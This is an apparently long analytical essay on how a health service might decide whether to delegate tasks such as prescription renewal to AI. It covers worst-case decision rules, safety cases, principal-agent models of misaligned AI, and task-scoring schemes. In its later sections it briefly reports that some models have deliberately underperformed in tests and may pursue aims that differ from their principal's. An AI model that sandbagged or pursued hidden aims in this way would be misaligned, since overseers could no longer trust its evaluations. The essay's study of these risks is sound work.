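A board that can't defend an estimate of 10% may still be able to defend a range. Under maxmin expected utility, a rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, the board judges each option by its lowest expected value across that range. Delegation is worth 130 − 380*p* QALYs a year, where *p* is the probability of the fault. If the range is 5% to 20%, the lowest value is +54, so the service should delegate. If it is 5% to 50%, the lowest value is −60, so the task should stay with people.

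The decision depends on whether the highest estimate is above the break-even point of 34%. If all the experts are below that, the service can delegate without making them agree on a figure. Sunstein recommends this kind of break-even reasoning wherever the uncertainty has limits. For example, a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth having, whatever the probabilities within that range. Maxmin expected utility matters when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, as with the panel whose members were split between 2% and 50%. Averaging their estimates narrowly favored delegation, but under maxmin the task stays with people.

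A decision-maker can also compromise by weighing the average result under a best guess against the worst case. *Certified Decisions* (2025), which analyses when to accept an analyst's recommendation, considers this approach because someone concerned only with the worst case will always choose the safe action if there is enough ambiguity. In the invented case, with 10% as the best guess, a person who compromised this way would delegate only if the best guess received more than 73% of the weight. It isn't clear what would justify any particular weight, so the compromise seems to replace one arbitrary number with another.

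Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is more a way of improving a plan than a decision rule. Analysts test a proposed plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for what the bad results have in common, and revise the plan to deal with it. In the invented case, they might vary the chance of a fault, the error rate it causes, the share of the savings that reaches patients, and the time the fault stays hidden. Many of the worst results would be those in which the fault lasts all year. The obvious revision is to delegate with close monitoring. If the service found any fault within a month and immediately returned the work to its staff, a faulty AI would cause a loss of about 21 QALYs instead of 250, and delegation would be better on average at any fault probability up to 86%. Even under minimax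 regret, full delegation would beat keeping people on the whole task if the service found faults within about six months, leaving aside the cost of monitoring. The assumption that faults are found within a month now needs defending, but unlike the 10%, detection time is something the service can work on.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Regulators know worst-case thinking best as the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a limited version, under which governments should take precautions against the worst case when it is catastrophic. His argument rests partly on human failings, because people can underestimate the expected losses from catastrophes, and politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. These failings are reasons to calculate expected value properly, and only his remaining ground,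 that some dangers have no known probability, is a reason to abandon the calculation.

Sunstein's later article discusses when abandoning it makes sense. The article starts from the philosopher John Rawls's three conditions for using maximin: the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic.

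The invented case meets at most the first condition. A sound AI would bring 130 QALYs a year, which a health service should care about, and 350 extra serious errors are grave but much less severe than the disasters Gardiner had in mind. The conditions better fit a proposal to let one AI adjust every infusion pump in a country at the same time to save each ward a few minutes a day.

Sunstein first objects that the principle is close to trivial when all the conditions hold, since anyone would make a tiny sacrifice to avoid a possible catastrophe. Real precautions usually require giving up a good deal, and eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate large gains in health and safety. Earlier writers gave nuclear power and genetically modified crops as clear cases for maximin, but Sunstein observes that these examples now look badly out of date.

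Sunstein points out in *Paralyzing Principle* that there are risks on all sides, so taking precautions against every danger forbids every step, "including no step at all". Suppose the health service refuses any option that might cause serious errors it could have avoided. It can't delegate the task, because the AI may be faulty. It can't keep the task with people, because the AI may be sound, and staff would then make 30 errors a year that the AI would have avoided. It can't rely on human review either, because a reviewer may miss something.

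Maximin avoids this paralysis by comparing worst cases, but it favours human work here only because the example sets the result of human work at zero in every state. If a staffing crisis could cause a loss of 300 QALYs a year, human work would have a worse worst case than delegation, and maximin would require the service to delegate. Examining only the AI's worst case leaves out this comparison and biases the assessment against delegation.

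### One model failing everywhere at once

Staff errors are mostly separate events. If they are independent, a service that averages 50 serious errors a year will almost always have between 30 and 70. The AI averages 58, but it makes about 20 in some years and about 400 in the rest.

The difference grows when many services buy the same model. If 50 services, each the size of the one in the example, used unrelated AIs, each with its own 10% chance of a fault, about five would have a faulty one, and more than a dozen would be very unlikely. If all 50 used the same AI, there would be a 90% chance of 1,500 fewer serious errors a year than with staff and a 10% chance of 17,500 more. Both arrangements produce 400 extra errors a year on average, so they come out equal in an expected-value calculation that only adds up errors.

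There are good reasons to treat delegation by one service differently from delegation by 50 services that share a model. If one service is in trouble, a neighbouring hospital can take in its patients or lend it staff, but nobody can do this for 50 at once. Returning the task to people would then take far longer, which increases the loss from reversing the decision and can make it better to wait before delegating. However, 50 services that pool their reports should notice a common fault sooner, and the supplier may be able to correct it everywhere with one update. Human errors can also be correlated, for instance when a mistaken guideline misleads every doctor who follows it, but a shared model seems to repeat a mistake much more efficiently.

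A regulator could require services to use different models, though this helps only to the extent that the models' faults are independent. Under strict maximin, this variety would count for nothing because all the models could still be faulty, which is another sign that the rule leaves out too much.

The worst case also depends on whether the AI and its reviewer tend to make the same errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives conditions under which adding an AI's prediction to a person's is guaranteed to improve accuracy, even if their exact relationship is unknown. An informative AI is guaranteed to help if its errors are unrelated to the person's or tend to go in the opposite direction. If their errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI and a less reliable person, in proportion to the correlation. In the example, the reviewers'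 worst-case value depends on the share of errors they catch when the AI is faulty. That share could fall below 40% if the reviewers and the AI rely on the same outdated record.

### Looking for failures in advance

Engineers have long had to approve machines without knowing their failure rates. They use methods that first identify how harm could happen and estimate its likelihood only later, or not at all.

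In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure. The team commonly scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. For software that renews prescriptions, using an old kidney test might score 9 × 3 × 8 = 216, and sending the renewal to the wrong pharmacy 3 × 6 × 2 = 36.

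FMEA scores are less objective than they look. The frequency score is a rough estimate of probability, so the problem of unknown probabilities remains in a cruder form, and a deadly failure that is rare and easily noticed can score lower than a common nuisance. FMEA also tends to consider one failure at a time. Its main value for delegation is probably its list of failures, which may include some that nobody had put in the decision tree.

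System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for analyzing hazards across a whole system, including the people in it. The analyst names the losses to prevent, draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives, and then asks how each control action could be unsafe.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for a prescription-renewal AI |
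|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The AI fails to renew an epilepsy drug |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | It renews a drug that a hospital doctor has stopped |
| The timing or order is wrong | It renews before a blood test result arrives |
| It ends too soon or goes on too long | It keeps renewing a drug meant for two weeks |

Finally, the analyst looks for ways each of these could happen. A hospital doctor might stop a drug on Monday, but the letter saying so might not reach the patient's record until Thursday. If the AI renews the drug on Wednesday, the patient is in danger. FMEA could easily miss this because the software, the doctor and the post all worked as intended. The remedy is a rule for the whole system, such as one that stops the AI from renewing any prescription for a patient who has just seen a specialist until the specialist's letter arrives.

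STPA is appealing when probabilities are unknown because it doesn't need them. But without them, it can't show whether the remaining danger is small enough to accept, or whether staff working with the same late letters would do better.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

A safety case combines such analyses into a single argument. Whoever wants to delegate the task has to make that argument, and if it fails, the task is not delegated. For the renewal software, the main claim might be that it makes serious errors no more often than staff do on repeat prescriptions for adults in stable health. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support the main one, such as the claim that the software always stops when a test result is missing.

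Liu and Liu (November 2026) propose an "autonomy safety case" for clinical AI, which ties a system's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and lists the remaining risks. If a condition that supports the safety case fails, the service withholds the action, moves it to a lower level of autonomy or suspends it. If the laboratory results feed broke down, for example, the renewal software might go back to preparing orders for a doctor to release. Making authority conditional in this way suits ambiguity well, because the service can check whether the feed works without knowing how likely it was to fail.

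At least one AI company is working towards safety cases for its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. Measures like these could serve as evidence in a safety case, but they concern how the company handles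 its models, so a hospital would still need its own safety case for letting a model renew prescriptions.

The burden of proof is the disputed part. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to treat wrongly adopting a new option as worse than wrongly keeping the old one, and a safety case that covers only whether the AI is safe enough can lead to rejecting an AI that is safer than the staff. Including the comparison with staff in the main claim, as in the prescription example, mostly answers this objection. There is still a practical argument for putting the burden on those who want to delegate, because they usually know the most about the system and gain the most from approval. For the same reasons, someone else should judge the case.

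### What worst-case rules can cost

Defenders of expected value reply that these rules replace a guess about probabilities with a guess about how bad the worst state is. If a faulty AI could lose 1,500 QALYs a year instead of 250, the share of cases to delegate under minimax regret falls from 34% to 8%. The board could always add a still worse state, and the usual reason for leaving it out is that it is too unlikely to take seriously. Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic is also a judgement about likelihood, so the board still relies on probabilities when it decides which states to list.

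The rules can also leave out what people do know about the probabilities. If the 10% estimate is right, delegating a third of the cases gives up about 60 of the 92 QALYs a year. If the true figure is 50%, this split loses about 21 a year on average, compared with 60 for full delegation. The split therefore protects against a bad estimate, but it is worthwhile only if the estimate could be very wrong.

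Maximin is much harder to defend. Suppose several similar hospitals have used the AI without trouble, and independent engineers put the chance of a fault at 1%. Delegation would then prevent about 26 serious errors a year on average, or 260 over ten years. A board that followed maximin would still refuse to delegate, even if the chance of a fault were one in a million. Patients would be harmed to guard against a fault that almost certainly doesn't exist. This objection is weaker if the chance is 10%, because the AI would then make more serious errors than the staff on average, and the board's refusal would instead sacrifice the health benefits that the savings could have paid for.

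## Judging the AI as an agent whose aims may differ from ours

The methods so far treat an AI much like a drug, with benefits, an error rate and possible hidden faults. But an AI that acts alone is more like an employee because, unlike a drug, it chooses between actions and becomes more dangerous when a hospital gives it access to another computer system. An employer deciding what to delegate to a new member of staff considers how good the person's judgement is, whether the person wants what the employer wants, and what the person would be able to do. A skilled employee who cares only about clearing the patient queue can do a lot of harm, and more if allowed to prescribe.

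In what economists call the principal-agent problem, a principal hands a task to an agent whose motives may differ from the principal's. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites Wouter Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is efficient only when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that AI agents may come to act for other people and organisations, with objectives the principal doesn't know.

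In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) ask whether regulators should license clinical AI as they license doctors. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a possible process in which the AI would have to match the median human score on the US medical licensing exams and then work under supervision, as a resident does. It would then get a time-limited licence for a defined scope, which might include taking patient histories but not prescribing without a clinician. The exams would test the AI's knowledge, the supervised period would show how it behaves, and the scope would limit what it can do.

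In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison into a formal method. They judge an AI by how accurate its beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and its reach, meaning the decisions and actions open to it. People already delegate to imperfectly aligned agents, such as financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, so the practical question is whether an AI is aligned enough for a particular use.

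### Handing over any decision whatever

Suppose for now that the agent wants exactly what the principal wants and differs only in its beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, asked when the principal should be willing to give such an agent power of attorney over every possible decision. Their answer is a condition called total trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, E(X) is the agent's estimate of it, E_π is the principal's own expectation, and t is any threshold. If a doctor learns only that the AI puts a patient's risk of bleeding at 10% or more, the doctor's own estimate must then be at least 10%. The same must hold for every other quantity and threshold.

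Dorst and colleagues proved that total trust is equivalent to being willing to delegate any decision. An example shows why a gap in trust rules this out. Suppose that when the agent values a gamble at 10 or more, the principal expects it to be worth only 8. If the agent had to choose between the gamble and a sure payment just under 10, it would take the gamble when the principal would rather have the money.

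Total trust doesn't require the principal to copy the agent's estimates. *Local Trust*, an essay based on the same work, gives the example of a slightly overconfident forecaster. When she says 75%, the listener puts the chance of rain at 70%, but would still rather let her decide how to bet on rain than decide without her forecast. The listener would do even better by hearing the forecast and then deciding. So a doctor could totally trust an AI and still have a reason to review its output. Total trust shows that the AI alone is at least as good as the doctor alone, but not that it is as good as a doctor who has seen the AI's estimate and knows how to weigh it.

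If the agent may also have different values, the condition becomes much stricter. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal should then be willing to delegate any decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to agree with its preferences. Whenever she would then prefer one action to another, the agent must prefer it too, which amounts to near-perfect alignment.

The proof again constructs a bad case. If the principal and the agent would disagree about even one pair of actions, someone could devise a decision that offers just that pair in the situations where they disagree and makes no difference elsewhere. The agent would choose the action that the principal thinks is worse, so she should not delegate that decision. The proof assumes that the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and that the range of possible actions is rich enough to construct such decisions.

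The theorem is demanding because it covers every possible decision, and one bad case, however rare, is enough to fail the test. That makes it a good argument against giving a general-purpose assistant open-ended authority over a hospital, but it has little bearing on a narrow task such as handling repeat prescriptions.

### Handing over one kind of decision

For a particular context, Herrmann and colleagues use a weaker test. The principal considers the cases that are likely to arise, works out what she and the agent would each do, and adds up the cost of the wrong choices:

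Expected loss = sum over cases of (probability of the case × cost of a wrong choice in it)

If a person and an AI agent would face the same cases, the person should delegate when the expected loss from the agent's decisions is no greater than from her own. She can accept some choices she dislikes, as long as the agent's better information makes up for them.

In the paper's main example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she decides for herself, she always opens it and gets 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide after he learns one value that the box does not contain, but his aims differ from hers. Half the time he values opening it by 4 more than she does, and half the time by 3 less.

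| Value Bob rules out | Values left | Alice's payoffs if Bob is too keen | Alice's payoffs if Bob is too reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3 or 8 | He opens: 3 or 8 | He opens: 3 or 8 |
| 3 | −5 or 8 | He opens: −5 or 8 | He refuses: 0 or 0 |
| 8 | −5 or 3 | He opens: −5 or 3 | He refuses: 0 or 0 |

The 12 payoffs are equally likely and add up to 23, so delegating is worth 23/12, or about 1.92. Alice should decide for herself, but only by a small margin. The paper reaches the same conclusion by a wider margin because its total of Bob's gains leaves out two entries in its table, a 3 and an 8. Including them changes Bob's score from −0.92 to −1.83 on the paper's scale, where lower is better, compared with −2 for Alice.

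If Bob shared Alice's aims, delegating to him would be worth 28/12, or about 2.33, to her. Alice therefore gains 0.33 from his information and loses 0.42 from his different aims. A bias of less than 1 in either direction would never change his choice, so Alice could ignore it.

In another of the paper's examples, the misaligned agent is worth using, at least if his fee is low. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice would leave it shut. Bob again rules out one value, but he weighs sums of money by their square roots, so he opens some boxes that Alice would not. Letting him decide still gains her about $23 on average. The paper concludes that Alice should delegate even if she pays Bob $50, but the score it reports for him leaves out the fee. Even if she paid only when he opened a box, she would lose about $2 on average.

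### What the agent is able to do

An agent with greater reach than the principal faces different decisions, so the principal has to compare total payoffs, not just mistakes. Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims, but Alice can choose among three boxes and Bob can choose among those three and two better ones. Alice averages 0.67 a box and Bob averages 1.9, so she could pay him up to about 1.2 a box and still come out ahead. Even an agent who wanted to harm her would be worth using if his worst option were better for her than her best one. But greater reach can also make delegation much worse, for example if an AI can manipulate people in ways that a human clerk could not.

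In the invented case, suppose that the hidden fault is a fault in the AI's aims, so that a faulty AI cares about closing cases and not about patients. If the payoffs are the same as before, delegation still gains 92 QALYs a year on average, because a patient harmed by bad aims loses as much as one harmed by bad judgement. Now suppose the supplier offers a version that can also change doses. That power would bring another 20 QALYs a year if the AI is sound and lose another 1,000 if it is faulty:

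0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82 QALYs a year

The wider version is still 10 QALYs a year better than leaving the task to people. A board that compared only those two options would approve it and give up the 82 QALYs a year that the narrow version would add beyond that. The narrow task is worth delegating if the chance that the AI has bad aims is below 34%, but the power to change doses is worth adding only if that chance is below about 2%.

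*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) examines partial delegation, in which the agent acts alone but only within limits. In one of its models, the harm from giving an AI full discretion is the square of the AI's average bias plus the variance of the principal's beliefs about the bias, so uncertainty about an AI's aims causes harm even when the average bias is zero.

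In a simple model, an AI sets doses, the right dose is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and harm is the square of the error. If the AI always overshoots by 0.2, the average harm is 0.04. If there is an even chance that the AI never overshoots or always overshoots by 0.4, the average harm is 0.08, barely below the 0.083 from giving everyone the middle dose. Capping the dose at about 0.72, the best limit in this model, cuts the harm to 0.044, but patients who need more than that get too little. Asking the AI about its aims would not help in this model, because an AI that overshoots can give the same answers as one that does not.

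### Cases a person cannot tell apart

Someone who delegates only some cases has to sort them, and can sort them only by what they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and a machine that have access to different features of each case. For example, a doctor might know how a patient seems in the consulting room, while the software has data on trends in thousands of blood tests. Cases that look the same to the person form a group, and the person has to delegate the whole group or none of it.

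Their example has 16 equally likely cases in four groups. In one group the right action is always the same, so the person never makes a mistake, but that group is very hard for the machine. The person does badly in the other three. Loss is the squared distance from the right action, and the person working alone averages a loss of 204.

| Machine | Average loss working alone | Average loss when the person chooses which groups to hand over |
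|---|---|---|
| Best stand-alone machine | 202 | 54.5 |
| Best delegate | 268 | 5.3 |

The best machine for delegation does much better on three of the groups than the best stand-alone machine, because its design doesn't have to account for the fourth group, which the person would never hand over. A hospital that chose between the two by their accuracy on all cases would buy the wrong one.

The better delegate is also more dangerous if it is given cases from the group it was designed to ignore. Its average loss in that group is about 1,049, compared with 590 for the stand-alone machine. If a service bought it and later let its staff go, the worse of the two systems would handle every case. A supplier may even want its product to get those cases, and Greenwood and colleagues show that a machine designed for the widest possible use can make the team perform much worse.

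The model assumes that people know which groups the machine handles better, perhaps from experience. Finding the best delegate is also computationally intractable in general. In simulations, repeatedly redesigning the machine for the cases people handed over often came close to the best result, but this approach requires using inferior versions along the way.

### Whether an AI has aims in this sense

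The two theorems assume that the principal and the agent both maximise expected utility, meaning that each has stable preferences and chooses the option that is best on average according to its own probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this assumption rarely holds in practice, especially for neural networks.

The evidence on language models is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's answers. The rankings predicted about 94% of choices that the researchers had held back, which looks very much like stable preferences. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

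Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ran a test closer to clinical work. They gave models patient descriptions and asked separately for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the answers they inferred how much weight each model gave to a missed case relative to a false alarm. The inferred weights accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. When the prompt included a probability, the figure rose to between 85% and 100%, but the weights also changed. A model's apparent aims can thus depend on the wording of the request. The models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may be more consistent.

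Herrmann and colleagues reply that if broad delegation is hard to justify even with a transparent, rational agent, it must be harder to justify with an opaque one. This defends their negative result well, but it does not support a decision to delegate. The test for a particular context depends less on assuming a transparent, rational agent, because it needs only a prediction of what the AI will do in each case, whatever the cause. Stable aims would make that prediction easier. Without them, good performance on ten thousand ordinary prescriptions may be a poor guide to how the AI would handle an unusual one.

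### Where the probabilities about aims would come from

Alice knows that Bob's bias is either +4 or −3, with equal probability. Nobody has such figures for a real AI, so the objection to the 10% estimate applies here at least as strongly. Asking the AI about its aims doesn't seem to help. In the study by Yamin and colleagues, the weights that models said they used matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions. Inferring aims from choices works better, but only for the kinds of choice that someone has tested.

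The comparison with an employee is weakest here. An employer has references and long experience of other people, and can expect most staff to fear losing their jobs. Under the licensing proposal, as Penn LDI describes it, boards could put an AI on probation, require changes to it, or revoke its licence. Clinicians, hospitals or developers would be liable for harm, depending on how much autonomy the AI had. These penalties would give those parties a reason to be careful, but there is little reason to expect the penalties to deter the AI itself.

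A board without a reliable probability can still restrict what the AI can do, so that less depends on the estimate. A rough estimate is enough for the narrow task, but before letting the AI change doses, the board would have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and no current method seems able to do that.

The board could also try to learn about the AI's aims by using it. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating delegation as a repeated choice, in which the principal sometimes decides herself and sometimes delegates, gradually shifting towards whichever works better. In their preliminary simulations, this usually led to the right policy. But they point out that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, and they recommend their main method for one-off or high-impact decisions. A board also has the least evidence about the AI's aims for those decisions. Trials on safer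 tasks can provide only some of the missing evidence, because an AI may behave differently when more is at stake, and some models have deliberately underperformed in tests.

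## Fixing in advance which kinds of task stay with people

A board that cannot judge a particular AI can still decide which kinds of task should stay with people, before any supplier offers it a system. It can score tasks on features such as how serious an error would be, and not delegate the high-scoring ones. Or it can hold that some decisions belong to people on principle, however well an AI performs.

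### Scoring the task

Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, proposed a simple early scheme in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016). It places each task on a map by how predictable the task is and how much harm an error would do. An "automation frontier" separates tasks for machines from tasks for people, and the more harmful an error would be, the more predictable a task must be before a machine takes it over. Spam filtering is fairly predictable and its errors do little harm, so software does it. Predicting diabetes fell on the human side in 2016, because the systems of the time made too many errors and each could do serious harm. Better data or a change in liability law can move a task across the frontier.

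Dhar doesn't say exactly where the frontier lies, but the invented case has enough numbers to calculate one. Delegation saves £25 a case, so it pays as long as the AI's extra errors cost less than that:

(AI's error rate − staff's error rate) × cost of an error < £25

| AI's serious errors per 10,000 cases | Highest cost per error at which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer (staff make 5) | No limit |
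| 5.8 (the expected rate) | £312,500 |
| 10 | £50,000 |
| 40 (the faulty AI) | About £7,100 |

The first row shows a weakness in Dhar's map, which measures predictability against chance rather than against the people who would otherwise do the task. If an AI makes fewer errors than they do, and its errors are no worse, a high cost per error is a reason to use it. Dhar does caution, however, that nobody can be sure what a machine will do in a situation that is new to it, a risk that average error rates would hide.

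Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from February 2026, has a longer list of eleven task features. Besides criticality, which is close to Dhar's cost of error, they include verifiability (how easily someone can check the result), reversibility, and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). The paper also notes that rigorous monitoring of a high-consequence task can cost more than having a person do it. But it sets no weights or cut-offs for the features, so two boards could rate a task the same on all eleven and still disagree about whether to delegate it.

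*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out a definite rule for project teams that mix staff and AI. The team rates how well structured the task is, how easily someone can verify the output, how serious an error would be, and how good the AI's record is on that type of task. The team then looks up the AI's level of autonomy in a matrix. At Tier 1 the AI assists a person, and at Tier 2 a person reviews everything it produces. At Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, and at Tier 4 the AI works alone within set limits, subject to audits. Some combinations of ratings rule out AI altogether.

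Renewing repeat prescriptions is a well-structured task. A pharmacist can verify a renewal with some effort, and an error can kill. If the AI has an established record, the matrix puts the task at Tier 1. If automatic checks made verification easy, it would be Tier 2, the highest tier a high-consequence task can reach, however good the AI's record. Under HAIF, the AI could therefore never renew prescriptions alone, even if it made a tenth of the errors that staff make.

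Taken literally, the matrix also gives a new AI no way to begin. The AI starts with an "unproven" record, which bars it from high-consequence tasks, and it can improve that record only through work at lower tiers. Running it in the background on real cases would be an obvious solution, but the matrix doesn't provide for that. Some combinations of ratings have no row, and Bara's example seems to depart from the matrix. It puts a script that alters live customer data at Tier 1, although the script combines high consequences with an "emerging" record, and the nearest row would bar AI. These faults look repairable, and nobody has yet tried the scheme in the field.

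Canada already requires federal departments to complete the questionnaire in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they automate an administrative decision. The 65 risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines which of four levels the system is assigned. Under the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, which start above 50%, a person must make the final decision.

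Questions about a system's impact on people carry at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about its data. A system that scored the maximum on impact and on the type of decision, but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and could decide alone. Real systems with such effects would also score points elsewhere, but the scoring doesn't guarantee enough to require a human decision. Good safeguards also reduce the score by 15%, which would bring a system with 98 points (58%) below the halfway mark and remove the requirement for a human decision.

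Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a department that knows little about its system may get more freedom to automate. Under a worst-case rule, it would get less. But the department has to repeat the assessment before launch, when it should know more.

### How scores misrank risks

There is still a good case for scoring. A hospital may have hundreds of tasks that an AI could do, and it can't run a full decision analysis on each. In Bara's scenario, a six-person team classifies two weeks' work in about half an hour. Officials who answer the same questions should reach similar levels, and Canadian departments must publish their results, so outsiders can challenge them. A fixed scheme also makes it a little harder for a cost-cutting manager to adjust a model until the result favors delegation.

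A score can put tasks in the wrong order. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox proved this for the risk matrix, a grid that sorts risks by probability and severity into colours, from green (lowest) to red (highest). Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) goes through the proof.

The size of a risk here means its probability times its severity. At a minimum, every risk in a red cell of a matrix should be larger than every risk in a green cell. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, since doubling the severity and halving the probability leaves the product unchanged, but the edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical. If a red cell and a green cell shared an edge, the curve through the middle of that edge would cross both cells, and some risks in the green cell would be larger than some in the red. Red and green cells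 therefore can't share an edge, and the matrix needs a third colour between them.

Cox added two more conditions. A small increase in both probability and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size should share a colour as far as possible at the two extremes. With these added, only one three-colour pattern is possible for a three-by-three grid, in which the left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

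Even this grid misranks risks. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and the cells divide each scale into thirds. A failure with probability 0.30 and severity 0.95 falls in the bottom row, so it is green, although its size (probability times severity) is about 0.29. A failure with probability 0.35 and severity 0.35 is yellow, although its size is only about 0.12.

A risk grid is even less reliable when severe failures are rare and mild ones common, as they often are. Suppose a two-by-two grid divides both scales at 0.5, and each failure's probability and severity add up to 0.75. A failure at 0.375 on both scales is rated low risk, though its size (probability times severity) is 0.14. One with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium, though its size is only 0.065. Every "medium" failure on this line is smaller than every "low" one, so a board choosing the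 larger of the two would be right more often by picking at random than by following the grid.

Cox's proof doesn't establish how often real matrices go wrong, and it doesn't directly cover schemes with more than two scales. But HAIF has a related defect, because its single "high" rating for consequences covers both an error that harms one patient and a fault that harms thousands. It seems sensible to use scores mainly to decide which tasks need a proper calculation, and to do that calculation for any task that could cause a catastrophe, whatever its total score.

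### Keeping evaluations with people

The philosopher Scott Robbins would decide which tasks to delegate by the kind of output they produce, without scoring them. In *What machines shouldn't do* (2025), he argues that people should not delegate evaluations to machines. The distinction is clearest in his earlier paper *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (2020), which discusses software that classifies images. Robbins would let the software report that a man is alone and loitering, which somebody can check, but not that he is "suspicious", because that word also judges him.

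Robbins gives four reasons:

- Nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, so nobody can know whether it works.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- Machines that evaluate could change our values. If police relied on such software, its idea of "suspicious" might gradually become theirs.
- We judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and current AI can't supply them.

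The first reason is probably the strongest, and it also matters to the calculating methods, because the decision tree needs an error rate and there is none without an agreed right answer. The fourth is more open to dispute. Today's language models readily give reasons for their verdicts, and although it is hard to tell whether those reasons produced the verdicts, the same is often true of people.

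Robbins's line depends little on how much harm an error would cause. An AI that keeps a patient's blood pressure within a range set by a doctor could kill the patient, but its performance can be tested, so Robbins's argument gives no reason to forbid it. The same argument would forbid an AI from choosing the best poem in a school competition. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* similarly holds that what to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on the stakes. It borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's contrast between asking which career is best for me and which stock will return the most. A board worried about injuries would need another rule for tasks that are dangerous but testable.

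Description and evaluation also overlap in practice. Calling a prescription "safe to renew" describes it but also includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Often the hospital can separate the two. Doctors could decide beforehand that a renewal is acceptable if the last kidney test was normal and less than six months old, and the AI would then only check whether those conditions are met. Much of the work that looks evaluative may only require applying a standard that people can set themselves.

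### Someone to answer for the decision

Another argument for keeping decisions with people is that a patient harmed by a doctor can demand an explanation and hold the doctor to account, but a machine can't be accountable to anyone. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven describe how responsibility can be lost even when everyone means well. In their example, the programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, so nobody both understands it and expects to answer for what it does. The same could easily happen between a software supplier and a busy clinic.

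This is a good argument for assigning responsibility before delegating, but it's less clear that a person has to decide each case. HAIF, for instance, requires a named human owner for every AI output at every tier. The law can also make a supplier or hospital pay for harm without finding anyone at fault. The remaining worry is that the named owner will be a convenient person to blame for a case they never saw.

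The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a gap in responsibility is sometimes welcome. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, whoever chooses between them may be troubled by the decision for life, and leaving it to a machine could spare them that. One objection is that drawing lots would work just as well. Danaher agrees that lotteries often have a place, but thinks there is still a role for machines. Robbins would presumably consider this one of the last choices that people should give up.

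Delegation may also affect what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports experiments in which people were more likely to request unethical behaviour from a machine than to engage in it themselves. When they had to spell out the rules the machine should follow, about 25% asked for dishonesty. With other ways of instructing it, between 50% and 85% did. But on one of the tasks, people gave human agents much the same instructions as machines, so part of the effect comes from delegating at all. An insurance manager who would never personally refuse a sick patient might still tell a system, or a subordinate, to bring costs down.

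### The right to a human decision

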